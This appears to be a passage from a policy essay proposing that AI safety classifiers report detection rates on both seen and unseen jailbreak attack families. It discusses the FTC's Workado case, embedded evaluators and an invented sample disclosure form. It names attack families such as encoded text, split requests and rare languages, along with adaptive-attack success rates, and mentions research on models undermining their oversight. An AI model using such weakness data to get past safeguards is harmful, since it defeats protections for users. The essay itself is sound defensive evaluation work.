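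In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute proposes principles for testing the measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. It followed this with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A score on unseen attacks would fit well into a safety case, because the developer would have to explain what the score is meant to prove. A 60% detection rate might be adequate evidence that a filter reduces casual misuse, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

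### The Workado case

US regulators have already acted against a company whose classifier did much worse on unfamiliar text than its advertising suggested. Workado sold a detector that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). In independent testing, the detector was 53% accurate on general text, according to a complaint issued in April 2025 by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

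The complaint also covered the training data. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material, but the FTC alleged that it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). By that account, the company had advertised a score for seen kinds of text as if it also applied to unseen kinds.

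The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC says the order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order and report on its compliance for four years. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

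The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for such claims is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

A safety classifier's vendor could face the same kind of complaint if it advertised its score on seen attacks as its general detection rate. But it could avoid the complaint by narrowing the claim to "98% on these public benchmarks", without measuring anything else. Under the order, Workado can't make unsupported claims, but it doesn't have to test its detector on unfamiliar text. The proposed rule would add that kind of requirement.

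### Evaluators inside AI companies

Someone with access to a vendor's records could check which attacks its classifier trained on. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

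These limits matter because a declaration of seen attacks would contain training information, which Anthropic gives as an example of commercially sensitive information. Two days before the announcement, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

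The first results show how much evidence redaction can remove. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

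Classifier scores should need less redaction than this. A competitor couldn't learn how to build a better model from a detection rate on an attack family. An evaluator could also confirm that a family was absent from the training data without revealing what the data contained.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The work is also limited in time and scope. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week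 review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither project is about which attacks a safety classifier has seen.

Critics doubt such access is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

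Apollo Research's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work would be especially useful here. If a company refused to let an evaluator see a classifier's training data, readers would at least learn that nobody had checked whether the "unseen" attacks were absent from that data. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims and report the outcome publicly. An evaluator could check, for example, the claim that "this classifier detects 60% of attacks from families absent from its training data."

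### The case for publishing both scores

Scores on seen attacks often fail to separate good classifiers from bad ones. Fomin's four probes, for example, had almost identical scores on seen datasets but not on unseen ones. Buyers can't easily make up for this by writing new prompts, because they don't know which attack families the vendor trained on and would learn little from a few dozen prompts.

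Publication would also give vendors a reason to improve their detection of unfamiliar attacks. At present, a company that spends money on this may see little or no gain on the public benchmarks that customers compare. Sangfor's updates, for example, greatly improved its scores on new threats but barely changed its average on general benchmarks. Under the proposed rule, customers would see the larger improvement, as long as someone kept replacing the unseen attacks.

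Large customers and organisers of public rankings could enforce the rule without a new law by refusing to buy or list classifiers that don't report scores for both seen and unseen attacks. This seems more realistic than relying on vendors to volunteer the scores, because a company that reports 60% on unseen attacks will look worse than a competitor that reports an unexplained 98%, even if its product is better.

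### Objections

Outsiders usually don't know what a classifier was trained on, so the rule would rely largely on vendors' own declarations. The Workado case suggests that a false declaration carries some legal risk in the United States, since the complaint covered the company's statements about its training data. But in that case the FTC could point to a poor result in independent tests. A vendor that secretly trained on an "unseen" attack family would get a good result, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

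Declarations are therefore the weakest basis for calling an attack unseen. An attack written after the vendor froze the classifier is a stronger basis, and one that uses a mechanism invented for the test is stronger still. Both also work when the vendor doesn't know what data the underlying model was trained on. But new mechanisms are hard to invent, so a test may include only one or two.

A vendor could also be truthful but define "unseen" loosely, for example by withholding one dataset of harmful requests but training on a similar one. Someone other than the vendor should choose the attack families, and the report should explain why each family is labeled seen or unseen and give its result. Whoever chooses will still have some freedom, because people can reasonably disagree about where one family ends and another begins.

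Vendors might also try to shrink the gap between seen and unseen detection rates instead of improving detection, most easily by changing the threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless prompts, seen attacks and unseen attacks follow three bell curves of equal width, and it detects 90% of seen attacks and 60% of unseen ones at a 1% false positive rate. The other rows in the table follow from these assumptions.

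| False positive rate | Seen attacks detected | Unseen attacks detected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| 0.001% | 26% | 5% | 21 |

A vendor can reduce the gap between seen and unseen scores by blocking ten times as many harmless prompts or by letting nearly every attack through. Neither method works if the tester fixes the false positive rate in advance. The vendor could still lower its seen score by training less thoroughly on known attacks or by choosing unusually hard ones for the seen test. It would have little reason to if buyers compared unseen scores, because a lower seen score would only make the product look worse.

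Small firms would find the rule more burdensome than large ones. The protocol in the previous section needs about 1,050 new attacks, 400 unusual harmless prompts, 400 seen attacks and 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. Suppose that writing a prompt takes 15 minutes and that two people each take two minutes to label it. Writing the 1,450 new attacks and unusual harmless prompts would then take about 360 hours, and labelling all 5,850 prompts would take 390. At $50 an hour, the total is about $38,000. These times and wages are invented, and the total excludes management, legal work and devising new attack families.

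Ten vendors could share one test and each pay a tenth of the cost, but only if the attack families were new to all ten. Attacks with newly invented mechanisms are again the best choice. A firm that can't afford this could run a smaller test. If its classifier detected 60 of 100 independent unseen attacks, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 69%. That is imprecise, but it is enough to show that a 90% score on seen attacks is a poor guide to the classifier's performance on the new ones. The smallest developers should be allowed to write "not tested", which is more informative than leaving the entry blank.

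A table of results by attack family would show attackers where a classifier is weak, though they can often find this out anyway. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a search attack typically needed only a few dozen queries to get past a classifier. But those experiments concerned prompt injection, and a published table would still save attackers time, which matters more if a single success could help someone build a weapon. For classifiers that guard against such harms, the tester could publish the lowest score without naming the attack family and give the details only to the vendor and vetted customers. For most other products, customers probably gain more from the table than attackers do.

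### Who should hold the unseen set

Neither the vendor nor a company that sells a competing classifier should hold the set, because each has an interest in the result.

Embedded evaluators are better placed to check training data than to hold test prompts. They work on the company's premises or systems, so any prompts they bring could leak. They also work with only a few large companies, while many safety classifiers come from smaller firms or research groups.

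A government body could hold the set at public expense. NIST already has a programme, AITE, for testing models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will start with models that process both images and text, so it is not yet suited to text attacks. Some foreign vendors might not want to send their products to a US agency, but the agency could still test any downloadable classifier, including Alibaba's, without the vendor's help.

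MLCommons is closer to being ready. It has reserve prompts, several outside suppliers and experience running a test in which the vendor couldn't see the prompts. It would need to grade classifiers separately from the chatbots they protect and add attack families absent from its practice set. A consortium also needs funding, and if most of it came from the companies being tested, readers would have reason to ask how the consortium chose the attacks.

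Dividing the work would probably be best. An independent body such as MLCommons or NIST would hold the prompts and run the test. An embedded evaluator, where there is one, would search the training data for each attack family, using only a written description of it, and tell the testing body whether the family was absent. The evaluator would do this without bringing test prompts into the vendor's offices or taking training data out.

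### A one-page disclosure form

A vendor could fit the necessary information on one page. All names and numbers in the following example are invented. The 95% intervals are calculated assuming that each prompt has its own template.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | ExampleGuard 2.1, frozen June 1, 2026 |
| Threshold | 0.62, set to flag 1% of 2,000 ordinary harmless prompts |
| False positives, other ordinary prompts | 22 of 2,000, or 1.1% (0.7–1.7%) |
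| False positives, harmless prompts in the same unusual formats as the new attacks | 36 of 400, or 9.0% (6.6–12.2%) |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Independent laboratory, paid a fixed fee by the vendor |
| Times the vendor has taken this test | One |
| Who checked the training data | Embedded evaluator, for the four named unseen families |
| Label disagreements in an outside check | 3 of 100 |

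The results by attack family come next. "Declared" means that the vendor listed the family as part of its training data.

| Attack family | Basis for the label | Author and date of prompts | Detected | Rate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Seen: declared | Vendor's sources, 2025 | 178 of 200 | 89% (84–93%) |
| Role-play | Seen: declared | Vendor's sources, 2025 | 190 of 200 | 95% (91–97%) |
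| All seen attacks | | | 368 of 400 | 92% (89–94%) |
| Fictional documents | Unseen: evaluator found none in training | Supplier A, July 2026 | 68 of 80 | 85% (76–91%) |
| Rare languages | Unseen: evaluator found none in training | Supplier A, July 2026 | 60 of 80 | 75% (65–83%) |
| Split requests | Unseen: evaluator found none in training | Supplier B, July 2026 | 52 of 80 | 65% (54–75%) |
| Encoded text | Unseen: evaluator found none in training | Supplier B, July 2026 | 44 of 80 | 55% (44–65%) |
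| Family withheld for security | Unseen: mechanism invented for this test | Supplier B, July 2026 | 16 of 80 | 20% (13–30%) |
| All unseen attacks | | | 240 of 400 | 60% (55–65%) |

The gap is 32 points, with an interval of about 27 to 37. Reference classifiers that trained on neither set had a gap of 12 points, so the unseen attacks' greater difficulty probably explains some of the drop but not all. The interval for all unseen attacks covers only chance variation within these five families, so it can't be used to predict performance on a sixth.

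The last part of the form covers adaptive attacks.

| Adaptive test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Outside team that knew the design but had no copy of the classifier |
| Budget | Up to 200 tries on each of 50 test cases |
| Feedback | The system's final response after each try |
| Attack success with the classifier on | 34 of 50, or 68% (54–79%) |
| Attack success with the classifier off | 45 of 50, or 90% (79–96%) |

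A buyer could learn things from this page that the 92% score on seen attacks does not show. A company whose users often paste in encoded text would see that the classifier misses almost half of encoded attacks and flags 9% of harmless prompts in unusual formats. A company that expects persistent attackers would see that they succeed in about two cases out of three.
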